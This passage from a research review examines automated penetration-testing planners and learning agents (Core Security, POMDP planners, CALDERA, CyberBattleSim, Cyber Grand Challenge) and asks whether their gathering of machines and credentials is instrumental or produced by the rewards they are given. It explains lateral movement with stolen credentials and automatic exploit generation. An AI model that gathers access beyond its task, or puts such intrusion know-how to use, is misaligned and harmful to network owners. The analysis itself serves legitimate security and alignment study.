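Hoffmann shows that these assumptions reduce the planning task to something much simpler. The facts about software and connections never change, so one can use them once to work out which exploits are possible and then discard them. Each remaining exploit has one precondition, control of the source, and one effect, control of the target. Draw a point for every machine and an arrow for every possible exploit, and give each arrow a length equal to the exploit's cost. If the goal is a single machine $t$ and the attacker starts at $s$, the best plan is the path that minimises

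$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c(m_{i-1},m_i),\qquad m_0=s,\quad m_k=t,$$

where $m_1,\dots,m_{k-1}$ are the intermediate machines and $c(m_{i-1},m_i)$ is the cost of the cheapest exploit from one to the next. This is the shortest-path problem, which textbook methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm solve quickly, much as they do for road maps.

With many target machines, the task becomes the Steiner tree problem: finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins the start to every target. This problem is much harder when the number of targets can grow without limit. Core Security used a general planner partly because it could handle several targets. Hoffmann adds that an off-the-shelf planner saved development time and could work with richer models later.

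The shortest-path result also settles whether a cheapest plan ever takes over a machine it does not use. Start at the target and trace the plan backwards, from each machine to the one that launched the exploit against it, until the trail reaches the tester's computer. Any takeover off this trail contributes nothing to the goal, and the plan still works without it. If every exploit has a positive cost, deleting the takeover makes the plan cheaper. A cheapest plan therefore contains no such takeovers. (The bookkeeping steps cost nothing in the published examples, so a cheapest plan could include a pointless connection, but not a pointless exploit.)

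This result is narrow, because the fastest path may not be the one with the fewest machines. Suppose the program could take over the target directly in 60 seconds, or take over a neighbouring machine in 10 seconds and reach the target from there in another 10. Going through the neighbour saves 40 seconds, so the planner chooses that route. The neighbour is not a landmark, since the direct route avoids it, so strictly speaking the planner has taken optional access. It does this only because its designers set it to minimise time. If they also added a penalty of more than 40 seconds for each extra machine, the same planner would attack the target directly.

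Other objectives can make additional machines useful in themselves. Sarraute describes attackers who add extra pivots between the starting point and the target to hide the attack's origin. Skandylas and Asplund (2024), in *Automated Penetration Testing*, go further and define a penetration test as an attempt to discover as much of a system and acquire as many of its capabilities as possible. Under that definition, all the access a program gained would be part of its assigned goal.

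Metric-FF does not guarantee an optimal plan either. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists its predecessor, FF, among planners that stop as soon as they find any plan that works. Such a plan may contain a detour or an unused takeover, which would be a by-product of the search, not a sign that the planner assigns value to control. In the 2010 tests, Metric-FF and SGPlan produced the same plans, apart from differences in order when there were several targets. This is only weak evidence that the plans were good, because SGPlan uses Metric-FF internally.

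The Core Security planner's access-seeking is clearly instrumental, and the network's layout and the cost function can fully explain it. If the tester added a quick direct route to the target, a minimum-cost plan would no longer include the intermediate machines. The planner is a poor test of the broader claim that systems tend to gather access because it is generally useful. It had a known target, a full map, permanent access and a cost for every exploit, so the claim gives no reason to expect stockpiling here. The planner also could not go outside its scope on its own, because its search covered only the machines and actions in its two input files.

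### Planning models in 2025 and 2026

Recent planning papers keep the preconditions and effects but differ in their other assumptions. In *SPEAR*, Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025) write that almost all earlier work assumed monotonicity, and they allow actions that make facts false. This makes deciding whether any attack path exists PSPACE-complete, as hard in general as identifying landmarks. *Safety Graph* (2026) reaches the same result for attacks on computer-controlled physical equipment. *RESTRAIN* (2025), which covers networks of household and industrial devices, assumes monotonicity to keep its graphs small.

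Other researchers have changed who writes the model, what the planner returns, or what it must know in advance. *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) uses language models to write PDDL descriptions from public reports of software flaws, and Metric-FF to check that a plan exists. Up to 78.6% of the descriptions passed. Ying and colleagues plan inside a single machine and return several alternative attacks. Their scoring rule gives 100 points for reaching the goal and at most 10 for brevity, so a long attack that works scores far higher than a short one that fails. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does not require full information in advance. A language model reads the result of each action and adds what it finds to the planner's list of facts. The published procedure never removes a fact, so if the attacker loses a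 machine halfway through, the planner continues as if the attacker still controlled it.

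## Attack planning under uncertainty

Core Security's planner depended on scans to find out what software each machine ran. The scans took time and generated network traffic, and the resulting description could still be wrong. (The connections between machines are less of a problem, because they rarely change.)

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented in 2012) made uncertainty part of the planning problem. Its planner decides which scans are worth running, what to do when an exploit fails, and when to stop.

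### Hidden states and beliefs

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see which state it is in. The hidden state includes the software on every machine and which machines the attacker controls. The planner uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Every action returns an observation. A scan might show that a machine accepts a certain kind of connection, and a failed exploit rules out the configurations on which it would have worked.

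After action $a$ and observation $o$, the planner turns its old belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ leads to $s'$. In this model the configuration fully determines each outcome, so after a scan or a failed exploit the planner deletes the states that don't fit the result and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With eight equally likely configurations, a scan that excludes four raises the probability of each of the others from 1/8 to 1/4. If the planner instead tries an exploit that works on only one of the eight and it fails, the probability of each of the other seven rises to 1/7.

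The starting belief comes from the previous test and a simple model of how users update software. Sarraute and colleagues call the update model reasonable but not realistic.

The reward for an action is the value of any machine it gains, minus penalties for time and the risk of detection. In one example, a machine is worth 100 and every action carries a penalty of 10. An exploit with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of $0.2\times100-10=10$, so it is worth trying. If a different exploit has already failed, a protection that blocks both is probably switched on. The chance of success then falls to about 5% and the expected value to $-5$, so the planner stops attacking the machine.

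*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) describes an earlier version of the model, first presented at a 2011 workshop, and shows how planning under uncertainty changes the use of scans. The usual practice was to scan for open ports and identify operating systems before attacking. The POMDP policy instead runs a single check that bears on the two most promising exploits, then tries the one more likely to work. It skips the operating-system scan because the information isn't worth the time.

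### What the planners could solve

The full model is accurate but very slow. In the workshop experiments, the input file for eight machines described 6,562 states, and the solver ran out of memory reading it. Each additional machine roughly tripled the number of states.

The 2012 method therefore solves a POMDP only for single machines. It divides the network at points that an attack must pass through, then chooses paths through each part and one machine through which to enter each subnetwork. It works backwards from the targets, adding the value of whatever lies behind a subnetwork to the reward for breaking into it. Sarraute and colleagues call this added value a pivoting reward. It gives instrumental value to a gateway that has no reward of its own, making the gateway worth attacking because of what it leads to.

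The researchers tested the method on a network structure that Core Security used for industrial testing. Only two machines carried a reward, one of 9,000 and one of 5,000, and each exploit or port scan reduced the total reward by 10. On networks of up to six machines, where the researchers could also solve the full model, the split method's attacks were worth 1.96% less than the full model's on average and 14.1% less at worst. These values were estimated from 2,000 simulated attacks, and the random variation was nearly as large as the differences. The average loss reached 4.37% with six machines, so the method may lose more on large networks. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always finished within 37 seconds.

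In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (2018), Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a list of possible configurations. A contingent plan is a tree with a branch for each observation. Their planner assumes that every untested link is open, takes the shortest path to a target, and finds a new path after a failure. They compared it with a POMDP solver and a version that chose at random, on tiny networks sampled from real scan data. The scores are expected rewards, with 1,000 for controlling a target.

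| Machines | Software flaws | POMDP solver | Contingent planner | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 291 in 0.75 s | 256 in 0.009 s | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 393 in 0.25 s | 316 in 0.12 s | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 270 in 587 s | 245 in 0.18 s | −14 |
| 3 | 6 | 139 in 3,349 s | 115 in 0.19 s | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | no result | 104 in 0.3 s | 7 |

The contingent planner scored at least 80% as high as the POMDP solver wherever both finished. It also produced plans for the real networks of two organisations, with 35 and 95 machines. Exact probabilities seem to help somewhat, but on these networks most of the benefit came from reacting sensibly to failure.

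Neither study compared the POMDP approach with Core Security's practice of scanning first and planning for one configuration. Sarraute and colleagues left that comparison for later work, and *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its outcome as uncertain.

### The Canadian Hacker Problem

Hoffmann proposed a simpler model that drops the hidden configurations and gives each exploit a fixed chance of success, which makes the task an ordinary Markov decision process. But a planner could then repeat an exploit with a 30% chance of success until it worked, even though on a real machine with the wrong software the exploit would fail every time. Hoffmann therefore allows each exploit only once against each target. The planner still can't learn from failure, because one failed exploit doesn't change the chances of the others.

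Hoffmann named this the Canadian Hacker Problem, after the Canadian Traveller Problem. The traveller has a map on which any road may be blocked, but learns whether a road is open only on reaching it, and may then have to drive a long way back. The hacker similarly learns that a link is blocked by trying the exploit, but can make the next attempt from any machine already compromised. A failed exploit therefore wastes only that attempt and requires no backtracking.

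The POMDP model has no action for finding passwords, but Sarraute and colleagues suggest representing a password as a set of extra routes, with an unfiltered connection from the machine that holds it to each machine it opens.

### The value of a second route

Suppose a payroll file is worth $V=100$ to a program. A direct attempt carries almost no penalty and works with probability $p=0.7$. The program could also take over a spare machine, for a penalty of $c=10$. If the direct attempt fails, the program then has probability $q=0.6$ of reaching the file from that machine, with no further penalty.

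If the direct attempt were certain to work, the spare machine would be worthless. Because it may fail, being able to fall back on the spare machine adds

$$(1-p)(qV-c)=0.3\times(60-10)=15$$

to the expected value, and the chance of getting the file rises from 70% to 88%.

The program does better to wait, however. If it takes the spare machine in advance, it pays the 10 whether or not it needs the machine, and the gain is only

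$$(1-p)\,qV-c=18-10=8.$$

If an attacker's first route fails, the second is still available because there is no journey back to make. In *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013) prove more generally that, when strategies are independent and every step in a strategy must succeed, the plan with the lowest expected cost completes one strategy, or fails in it, before starting another.

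Taking the spare machine early can be rational if the attacker might lose the chance to take it later. Let $d$ be the chance that a failed direct attempt cuts off access to the spare machine, perhaps by setting off an alarm. Waiting is then worth $15(1-d)$, which drops below 8 once $d$ exceeds about 47%. Hoffmann's model excludes this case because the network never changes and the attacker never loses access. On a real network, a failed attack can lock accounts or crash a server.

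The second route must also work despite whatever blocked the first. If one protection blocks both and $q$ falls to 5%, as in the earlier example, gaining access to the spare machine isn't worthwhile even after the direct attempt has failed.

The calculation complicates the distinction between required and optional access. Access to the spare machine is optional if the program takes it before the direct route has failed, but required afterward, because the only remaining route goes through that machine. The final list of controlled machines doesn't show when each was taken, and it may include machines from routes that later failed. To tell whether access was required, an investigator would need to know the order of events and what information the program had at each step.

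### Giving up and running out of budget

An attacker who may fail needs a rule for stopping. One approach is to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal while allowing the planner to give up at a fixed cost $G$. With a single attempt left, which costs $c$ and works with probability $p$, going on is better if

$$c+(1-p)\,G<G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{G}.$$

If $c$ is 10 and $G$ is 100, the planner stops when the chance of success falls below 10%. If $G$ is 300, even the exploit with a 5% chance is worth trying. The cost of giving up therefore determines how long the planner keeps trying to gain access, and Hoffmann notes that this cost is as hard to choose as a reward for reaching the goal. Shmaryahu and colleagues add that if giving up cost no more than an ordinary action, the planner would always give up immediately.

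Hoffmann prefers to give the attacker a fixed budget and maximise the chance of reaching the goal before the budget runs out. Different budgets can represent different kinds of attacker. This avoids having to assign a penalty to failure, but it also means that the attacker gains nothing by leaving part of the budget unspent. An exploit with a 5% chance of success is worth trying if the remaining budget covers it and there is nothing better to spend it on.

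A budget also strengthens the case for taking access early. In the payroll example, suppose the budget covers the spare machine. If $d$ is zero, taking the machine first and waiting both give an 88% chance of success, so the planner has no reason to prefer the plan with less access. If $d$ is even slightly above zero, taking the machine first is better, whereas $d$ had to exceed 47% when each action had a cost. A designer who wants a restrained planner should therefore assign a cost to each takeover rather than rely on a spending limit alone.

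The contingent planner follows a stricter rule and may give up only when the known blocked links cut off every target. It therefore continues as long as any route might still work, however small the chance.

Language-model agents usually don't put explicit numbers on their uncertainty. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that they handle it through pattern-matching. The agent's notes on the network go into the next prompt, and the model can disregard parts that are no longer true. This may be a good way to choose the next step, but it gives a designer no stopping threshold to inspect or adjust.

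### Paying for machines or for the target

The workshop model gives the planner a fixed reward for each machine it newly controls, because Sarraute and colleagues take the usual aim of a penetration test to be control of as many machines as possible, with a preference for some. The planner will therefore attack a machine that leads to no others if the expected reward exceeds the penalty for attacking, and it stops when further access is no longer worth the penalty. Rewarding access directly is a confound, because the planner's behavior then does not show whether access is useful for other goals.

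The 2012 experiments mostly avoid the problem, since only two machines had a reward. The POMDP solver that Shmaryahu and colleagues used as a comparison goes further, giving a reward only when the attack ends in control of a target. Gateways are still worth taking under such a reward, because the target's value passes back to them. Fallback routes also keep their value, since the calculation for the payroll file included no reward for the spare machine. The stopping rule still applies, but it uses the increase in the chance of reaching the target instead of the reward for each machine.

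The attacker has no general incentive to take over more machines. Once it is inside a subnetwork, taking over a neighbouring machine with no reward and no new connections gains it nothing, and any attempt carries a penalty, so the best policy is to give up on that machine at once.

The large experiments can't show how often a planner would guard against failure, because the split method commits to one entry machine in each subnetwork and doesn't switch to another if the attack fails. Sarraute and colleagues note that switching may be the better strategy. The full model could switch, and any benefit from switching is included in the small average loss they measured. But they could run the full model only on networks of up to six machines, which offered few alternative routes.

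## CALDERA and CyberBattleSim: systems that collect credentials

Core Security's planner could gain access only through exploits. Real intruders also log in with stolen passwords, and later researchers built programs that do the same. Two of the best documented are CALDERA, which MITRE uses to imitate intruders on real networks, and CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which programs learn to attack by trial and error. In both, it matters whether programs collect credentials as a means to another goal or because the designer asked for them.

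### One password, many machines

A controlled machine gives an attacker one position on the network, from which they can reach whatever that machine can connect to. An attacker can copy a credential and use it from any machine they already control to access every computer that accepts it. How many computers accept it depends on how the organisation's administrators have set up access. A help-desk account might give access to every desktop in a building, even if all the software flaws were fixed.

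In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) measured how far this effect could take an attacker. In what they call an "identity snowball attack", an intruder who controls one machine uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over more machines, then repeats the process from those. Their data covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts at one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. They drew an attack graph with an arrow from each machine to every account that had logged in there, and from each account to every machine it could administer, directly or through a group.

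The researchers then picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. The actual number of reachable machines may be far higher, because the researchers capped the published counts at 1,000 to protect the organisation.

This count leaves out the timing of logins, so it is accurate only if people keep returning to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement under the assumptions most favourable to the defender: no login recurs, and a credential disappears from a machine immediately after the login. An attacker starting from the median machine could still reach over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

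Nobody carried out these attacks. The figures are based on the assumption that an attacker with administrative rights on a machine can take it over, and Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that firewalls and other circumstances sometimes prevent this. They also studied only one organisation, although they expect many others to be similarly exposed. Even if the graph greatly overstates the danger, the effect is very large.

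One cause was that some machines gave administrative rights to groups containing thousands of accounts. Another was that a few powerful accounts logged in to a great many machines, whereas about 30,000 accounts logged in to only one each. Heat-ray, the tool that gives the paper its name, searches for small sets of arrows whose removal would break the graph into pieces, and learns from an administrator's answers which changes are practical. Of 1,000 sampled machines, 981 initially led to more than 1,000 others. The first round cut that number to 453, a drop that Dunagan and colleagues attribute to removing the rights of large groups. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 were left. A simpler rule that only restricted powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 776.

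A credential's value therefore depends on the network, like the value of gateway B in the small graph discussed earlier. However, an attacker usually can't tell what a credential is worth in advance. A map may show which machines lie behind a gateway, but the attacker has to search a machine to learn whose credentials it holds.

### What CALDERA knows

CALDERA imitates a real intruder's behaviour on a network so that the owner can test its defences, a practice called adversary emulation. It begins after the initial break-in. The user installs client software on the network's machines and chooses which techniques the program may use, and these choices largely set its scope.

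Miller, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, a paper they wrote in 2018, explain that the designers did not want users to have to supply a network map. Owners can hardly keep track of every detail, and entering it takes time. The attacker in their model therefore starts with control of one machine and a list of possible actions, and knows of no other machines or accounts. They write its task at time $i$ as

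$$\pi_i=\langle F_i,A,I,G\rangle,\qquad F_i\subseteq P,$$

where $A$ is the set of actions, $I$ the starting facts, $G$ the goal, and $P$ every fact that could be true or false on the real network. $F_i$ contains only the facts that the program can so far formulate. If it discovers an account named Joe, it can consider whether Joe is an administrator. Until then that possibility is missing from its model altogether.

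The POMDP planners also handled uncertainty, but their designers listed every possible configuration beforehand. That is feasible for an exploit, which either works or doesn't. Collecting the credentials stored on a machine may yield nothing, credentials for accounts the program had not discovered, credentials it can't use yet, or credentials it can use at once, and often yields a mixture. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty. The program can't make a complete plan in advance because later steps may involve people and machines it has not discovered.

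Their worked example shows a plan as seen by someone with a view of the whole network. The attacker controls one workstation and wants to reach another. It collects Steve's credential on the first workstation and uses it to log in to a second, then from there to a third. On the third it collects Ritchie's credential, which gives it access to the target. The attacker doesn't collect credentials on the second workstation because the route doesn't need them.

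An attacker without that view cannot know that the second workstation can be skipped. Any machine might hold the one credential that opens the target, so the attacker has a reason to search each of them. The system does not yet know what it will need, which is the first condition under which the convergence argument predicted optional access. As with the spare machine in the payroll example, a credential that proved useless may still have been worth looking for, given what the program knew at the time.

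### How CALDERA chooses its next action

At each step CALDERA finds the actions whose preconditions hold, builds plans that begin with them, and scores the plans. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, then adds what it has learned and starts again. The score of a plan with actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R(a_i)}{i},$$

where $R(a_i)$ is a reward that the designer attaches to each type of action. An action in second place counts for half its reward and one in fifth place for a fifth, so the program prefers to reach valuable actions early.

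CALDERA plans beyond actions with unpredictable results by using "hints", which make the planner assume the best outcome (Applebaum and Miller, 2017, *CALDERA*, conference slides). For example, the planner assumes that collecting credentials will yield a useful one every time. This assumption makes planning possible, but it also makes collecting credentials look more useful than it usually is.

If that were the whole design, collecting credentials would be clearly instrumental. The program would do it because a later action needs a credential. But the slides also give collecting a reward of its own. Taking data out of the network earns 100 points, collecting credentials 50, copying a file 5, and any other action 1. The slides show three ways to get sensitive files from a second machine without saying which one the program would choose. Applying the formula to those rewards gives these scores,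 with a second column for the case where collecting credentials earns only 1 point:

| Plan | Score with 50 points for credentials | Score with 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Use an exploit, take the data | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Collect credentials, log in remotely, take the data | 83.8 | 34.8 |
| Collect credentials, go through a shared folder in three actions, take the data | 72.4 | 23.4 |

With the 50-point reward for collecting credentials, the program collects them even though the exploit would reach the data in fewer actions. With a 1-point reward, it uses the exploit. The program switches to collecting credentials when the reward passes about 17 points. In this example, then, the reward set by the designer entirely explains why the program collects credentials.

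The reward values in the slides may only be illustrations. Code in the same slides gives connecting to a shared folder a value of 0, whereas the list of rewards implies 1. CALDERA's users could also change the rewards, and in a network with no exploitable flaw the program would have to collect credentials whatever the reward. Still, given this example, CALDERA can't be treated as a clear case of a subgoal produced by a goal and a list of preconditions alone.

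The scoring rule also doesn't account for what a particular machine is likely to hold. Miller and colleagues note that collecting credentials earns the same reward on any host, regardless of differences between hosts. They describe the program's behaviour as emergent and say that aiming it at a specific machine would take considerable manual work on the goal and rewards. A program built this way may keep collecting credentials after it has enough access for any particular purpose.

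### Did looking ahead help?

*Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (2016) introduced the scoring method and tested it against other strategies in simulation. *Analysis of automated adversary emulation techniques* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2017) continued the comparison. One program held the true state of a simulated network, while the attacker kept its own partial record and learned only what its actions revealed.

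Miller and colleagues summarise a comparison of three strategies. One worked through its actions in a fixed sequence. A greedy strategy skipped building plans. The planner invented a plausible version of the unknown parts of the network, worked out the best next action for it, repeated this with many invented networks, and chose the action that was best in the most networks. It did better than the other two. A variant that invented less, for example by guessing only who administered the machines it had already found, did significantly better still. The summary ranks the strategies but gives no scores.

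This is some evidence that an attacker benefits from choosing actions that help with later ones. It is weaker evidence for the value of credentials in particular, since the planner's advantage could have come from better scanning or better choices of target.

Both planning methods were too slow for CALDERA's much larger data model, so the working system searched all plans up to a fixed length. Its developers had not tested this search rigorously, but found that it could fully compromise their laboratory networks. They later dropped the search. In the online discussion *Adversary Mode in Caldera 2.x*, a developer tells a user that the default planner now runs its actions in sequence, so that version is following a list when it collects credentials.

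### Learning to attack in CyberBattleSim

CALDERA's designers specified what each action requires and achieves, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning has to discover which actions lead to reward. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a deliberately abstract simulation for studying such agents, in which no real exploit runs. The attacker starts in control of one machine, and its simulated attacks may reveal credentials or other machines, raise its privilege, or give it control of a machine.

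Microsoft's *graph_wrapper.py*, a code file from the project, shows one way the agent can receive information. This information includes, for each machine discovered so far, the agent's privilege there, some properties such as the operating system, and the known credentials. The agent can attack a machine it already controls, attack another machine from there, or connect to another machine. To connect, it must name the source, the target, the type of connection and a credential. With the file's default limits of 22 machines and 22 credentials, and the eight types of connection in its examples, the agent has up to 85,184 combinations to choose from, most of them presumably useless.

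The file also simplifies credentials. It lists each one with a single machine and a single type of connection, and according to a comment in the code, it ignores credentials that work for two types. These credentials are more limited than the powerful accounts in the Heat-ray study, so an agent that learns from the file has little chance to discover that one password may open a thousand computers.

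Microsoft says the attacker's reward represents the value of a node, meaning a machine, so a database server is worth more than a test machine. The description of the training results likewise says that the agent earns a reward each time it takes over a node. On this account, finding a credential earns no reward by itself, and credentials are useful only for reaching machines. But the account is a summary, and the code file only passes on a reward calculated elsewhere in the program, so neither shows whether the simulator also gives a bonus for finding a credential. The reward calculation in the version that trained an agent needs to be checked before its credential-seeking can be called instrumental.

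Even without such a bonus, only part of the agent's behaviour would be instrumental. It would collect credentials to gain control of machines, but controlling every valuable machine would be a goal assigned to it, as in the POMDP planner that earned a reward for each machine.

### How well the agents learned

The optimal attack in Microsoft's introductory example takes about 20 actions. Human players needed about 50 on their first attempt. An agent choosing at random had taken about 500 actions at the point Microsoft shows, and many of them failed because a firewall blocked them or the credential was wrong. In separate tests on a simple network of adjustable size, some methods improved over repeated attempts until they matched human players. One was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Others still performed poorly after 50 attempts.

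An agent that attacks the same network repeatedly may learn little more than a fixed list of moves. Microsoft therefore trained an agent on a network of size 4 and tested it on one of size 10, and also did the reverse. Its announcement reports that the agent performed "very well" both times, but shows only reward curves, with no numerical summary. These results rule out simple memorisation of machine numbers. But all the networks shared the same structure, so the test doesn't show how the agent would perform on a network with a different layout, where the useful credentials might be in unfamiliar places.

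Microsoft also reports that training agents to store and retrieve credentials is hard, because standard reinforcement-learning agents often have no internal memory. An agent without memory may not learn to connect finding a password with using it twenty steps later, unless the simulator keeps the password in the agent's observations. An agent's failure to seek credentials would therefore not show that they have little instrumental value, since the agent's design could be the cause.

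In 2019 Schwartz and Kurniawati used an earlier simulator to train agents that attacked networks with scans and exploits and were rewarded according to the value of the machines they gained. Unlike CALDERA and CyberBattleSim, these agents did not collect passwords, so the results concern only access to machines. Q-learning found the best attack on a range of small networks, but the methods became impractical as the networks and the number of actions grew. Fragkos and Jones later used the Network Attack Simulator, which grew out of this work, to compare two kinds of trained agent with brute-force and random attackers. In testing, the trained agents reached their objectives in fewer than 28 actions.

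### Reward shaping

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long attack may try thousands of times before it earns anything, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. This often speeds up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do.

Recall that going after access pays when the expected gain $V_1-V_0$ exceeds the cost $c$. A flat bonus $b$ for each new credential changes the condition to

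$$V_1-V_0+b>c.$$

A spare credential that opens nothing new has $V_1=V_0$. Without the bonus, the agent should leave it alone. If the bonus is larger than the cost, the agent should take it, along with every other useless credential it can find. Someone who saw only this behaviour could easily mistake it for a general tendency to accumulate access.

Shaping does not have to have this effect. The designer can give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, perhaps higher when the agent holds more credentials, and pay $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Over $T$ steps the discounted payments add up to

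$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero in every final state, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does in between. The agent gains reward for collecting a credential but loses it again before the end, so the best policy stays the same. A flat bonus can change the best policy because the agent keeps it.

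This guarantee covers only the best policy, which a trained agent may not reach. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) found that agents trained to defend networks were sensitive to both the absolute and relative sizes of their penalties. Attacking agents may well be equally sensitive, in which case even a small reward for credentials could matter more in practice than in theory.

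C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, the documentation of a successor to Microsoft's simulator, describes bonuses for actions such as owning, disrupting or discovering machines and collecting data, and penalties for others, such as invalid actions and those that a firewall blocks. The designers intend the agent to learn trade-offs suited to its goal. The simulator would therefore be a good place to test convergence, because agents with quite different goals could attack the same network. If all of them collected the same credentials without being rewarded for it, that would be much better evidence of convergence than any number of agents trained to own machines.

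### How to tell a means from a paid habit

An experiment could reward an agent only for reaching a final target, such as reading one file, and slightly penalize every action. Some test networks would require a credential to read the file. Others would be identical except for a direct route that made the credential unnecessary. An agent that collects credentials only to reach the target should do so in the first kind of network and stop in the second, once it knows about the direct route. A comparison agent that also receives a flat bonus for credentials should keep collecting them in both.

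The penalty for each action is essential, since without it an agent loses nothing by collecting useless credentials, and we would learn little from its choice. Trained agents need another check. If credentials were always necessary in training, an agent might keep collecting them out of habit when a direct route appears, even though it was never rewarded for collecting them. Training a new agent on networks that often have direct routes would separate that habit from the incentive. A planner is easier to test, because one can set the reward for collecting credentials to zero and run it again. In the example from the CALDERA slides, that change alone would make the program choose the exploit.

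The CALDERA comparisons varied the attacker's strategy, and Microsoft varied the learning method and the size of the network. Neither set out to separate an action's usefulness for later steps from the reward it earns directly. *Bounty Hunter* (2025), a newer planner that works with CALDERA, comes closer. It links actions through their preconditions and effects and uses rewards to steer towards a goal that the user chooses. Each action's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best actions that can follow it, up to a maximum depth (*Autonomous, reward-driven planning*). With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal worth 1,000 would add 729 to the value of an action three steps before it, even if that action had no reward of its own. If the goal lay beyond the maximum depth, it would add nothing to the action's value and give the planner no reason to prefer that action.

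Bounty Hunter's *Emulating an APT29 Campaign* describes a test modelled on APT29, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The developers gave the planner all of CALDERA's actions in no particular order, the name of the network interface to scan first, and a high reward for the final action, which used authority over the whole network domain. The planner collected the necessary information on its own, including a domain administrator's credentials. By this account, the developers did not give credential collection a high reward, so the best explanation is that the planner collected the credentials because the final action depended on them.

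The collecting was therefore instrumental, but the access was required for the final action. The test shows that a program can work backwards from a distant goal to a password nobody told it to find. The developers report no matching run in which the final action needed no credentials, so their account doesn't show whether the program would have collected the password anyway.

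## The Cyber Grand Challenge

The attack programs described so far chose from lists of actions that people had written. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of a contest for systems that had to discover their own attacks. Seven systems received software they had never encountered. Without help from their designers, they looked for flaws in it, exploited those flaws in their opponents' copies and repaired their own copies.

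In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a successful attack gave the attacker almost no access it could keep, even though a system that can break into unfamiliar software seems well placed to collect access. The organisers found no attempt to interfere with the contest's infrastructure.

### Automatic exploit generation

Core Security's planner took existing exploits and worked out an order in which to use them. Automatic exploit generation handles the earlier step of creating an exploit. The program receives software, often without its source code, and has to find an input that makes the software misbehave in a way that would help an attacker.

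*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) described Mayhem, a system of this kind from Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem supplied a working exploit with every flaw it reported, so its users didn't have to separate real dangers from false alarms. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), written by one of Mayhem's designers, describes a study that ran it on 37,391 programs from the free operating system Debian. With about five minutes of computing per program, Mayhem found 13,875 new flaws and produced 250 exploits that would open a command line, which suggests that finding a flaw was much easier than turning it into access.

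The systems in the final relied mostly on fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on many slightly altered inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of its code. It is fast but tends to get stuck at checks for a specific value, such as a password. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates what value would make the program take a particular path. It can get past such checks, but it is slow, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

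Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, entered a new version of Mayhem that passed work back and forth between fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing was the final step in finding 67% of the flaws Mayhem discovered, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the program. Mayhem also prepared several patches for each program, tested whether they broke functions or slowed the program down, and chose among them.

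The security company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia built Xandra. According to GrammaTech, it ran 210 groups of fuzzing programs on 2,400 processor cores. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* explains that Xandra also used recordings of ordinary traffic to the contest's programs as starting inputs. Xandra threw out recordings that reached no new code, so its slower symbolic analysis could concentrate on the rest.

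Shellphish, a team based in a university laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, built Mechanical Phish. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that fuzzed programs until they crashed, then tried a fixed list of methods for turning each crash into an exploit. It patched programs with general protections that it could apply without knowing where the flaw was.

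### Who delivered the exploits

More than 100 teams entered the contest. Each of the seven finalists had its own copy of 82 "challenge sets", small network services made of one or more programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Over 96 rounds of at least five minutes each, a finalist's system could submit patched copies, filters for its incoming traffic, and attacks on particular rivals.

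None of the systems connected to a rival's computer. In the talk *CGC Monitor*, Thompson and Vidas (2018), two members of the organising team, explain that the organisers ran all the services themselves, on separate computers for each team. A system sent its attack to the organisers, who launched it from a dedicated machine. The systems therefore chose their targets but did not have to find a way to reach them.

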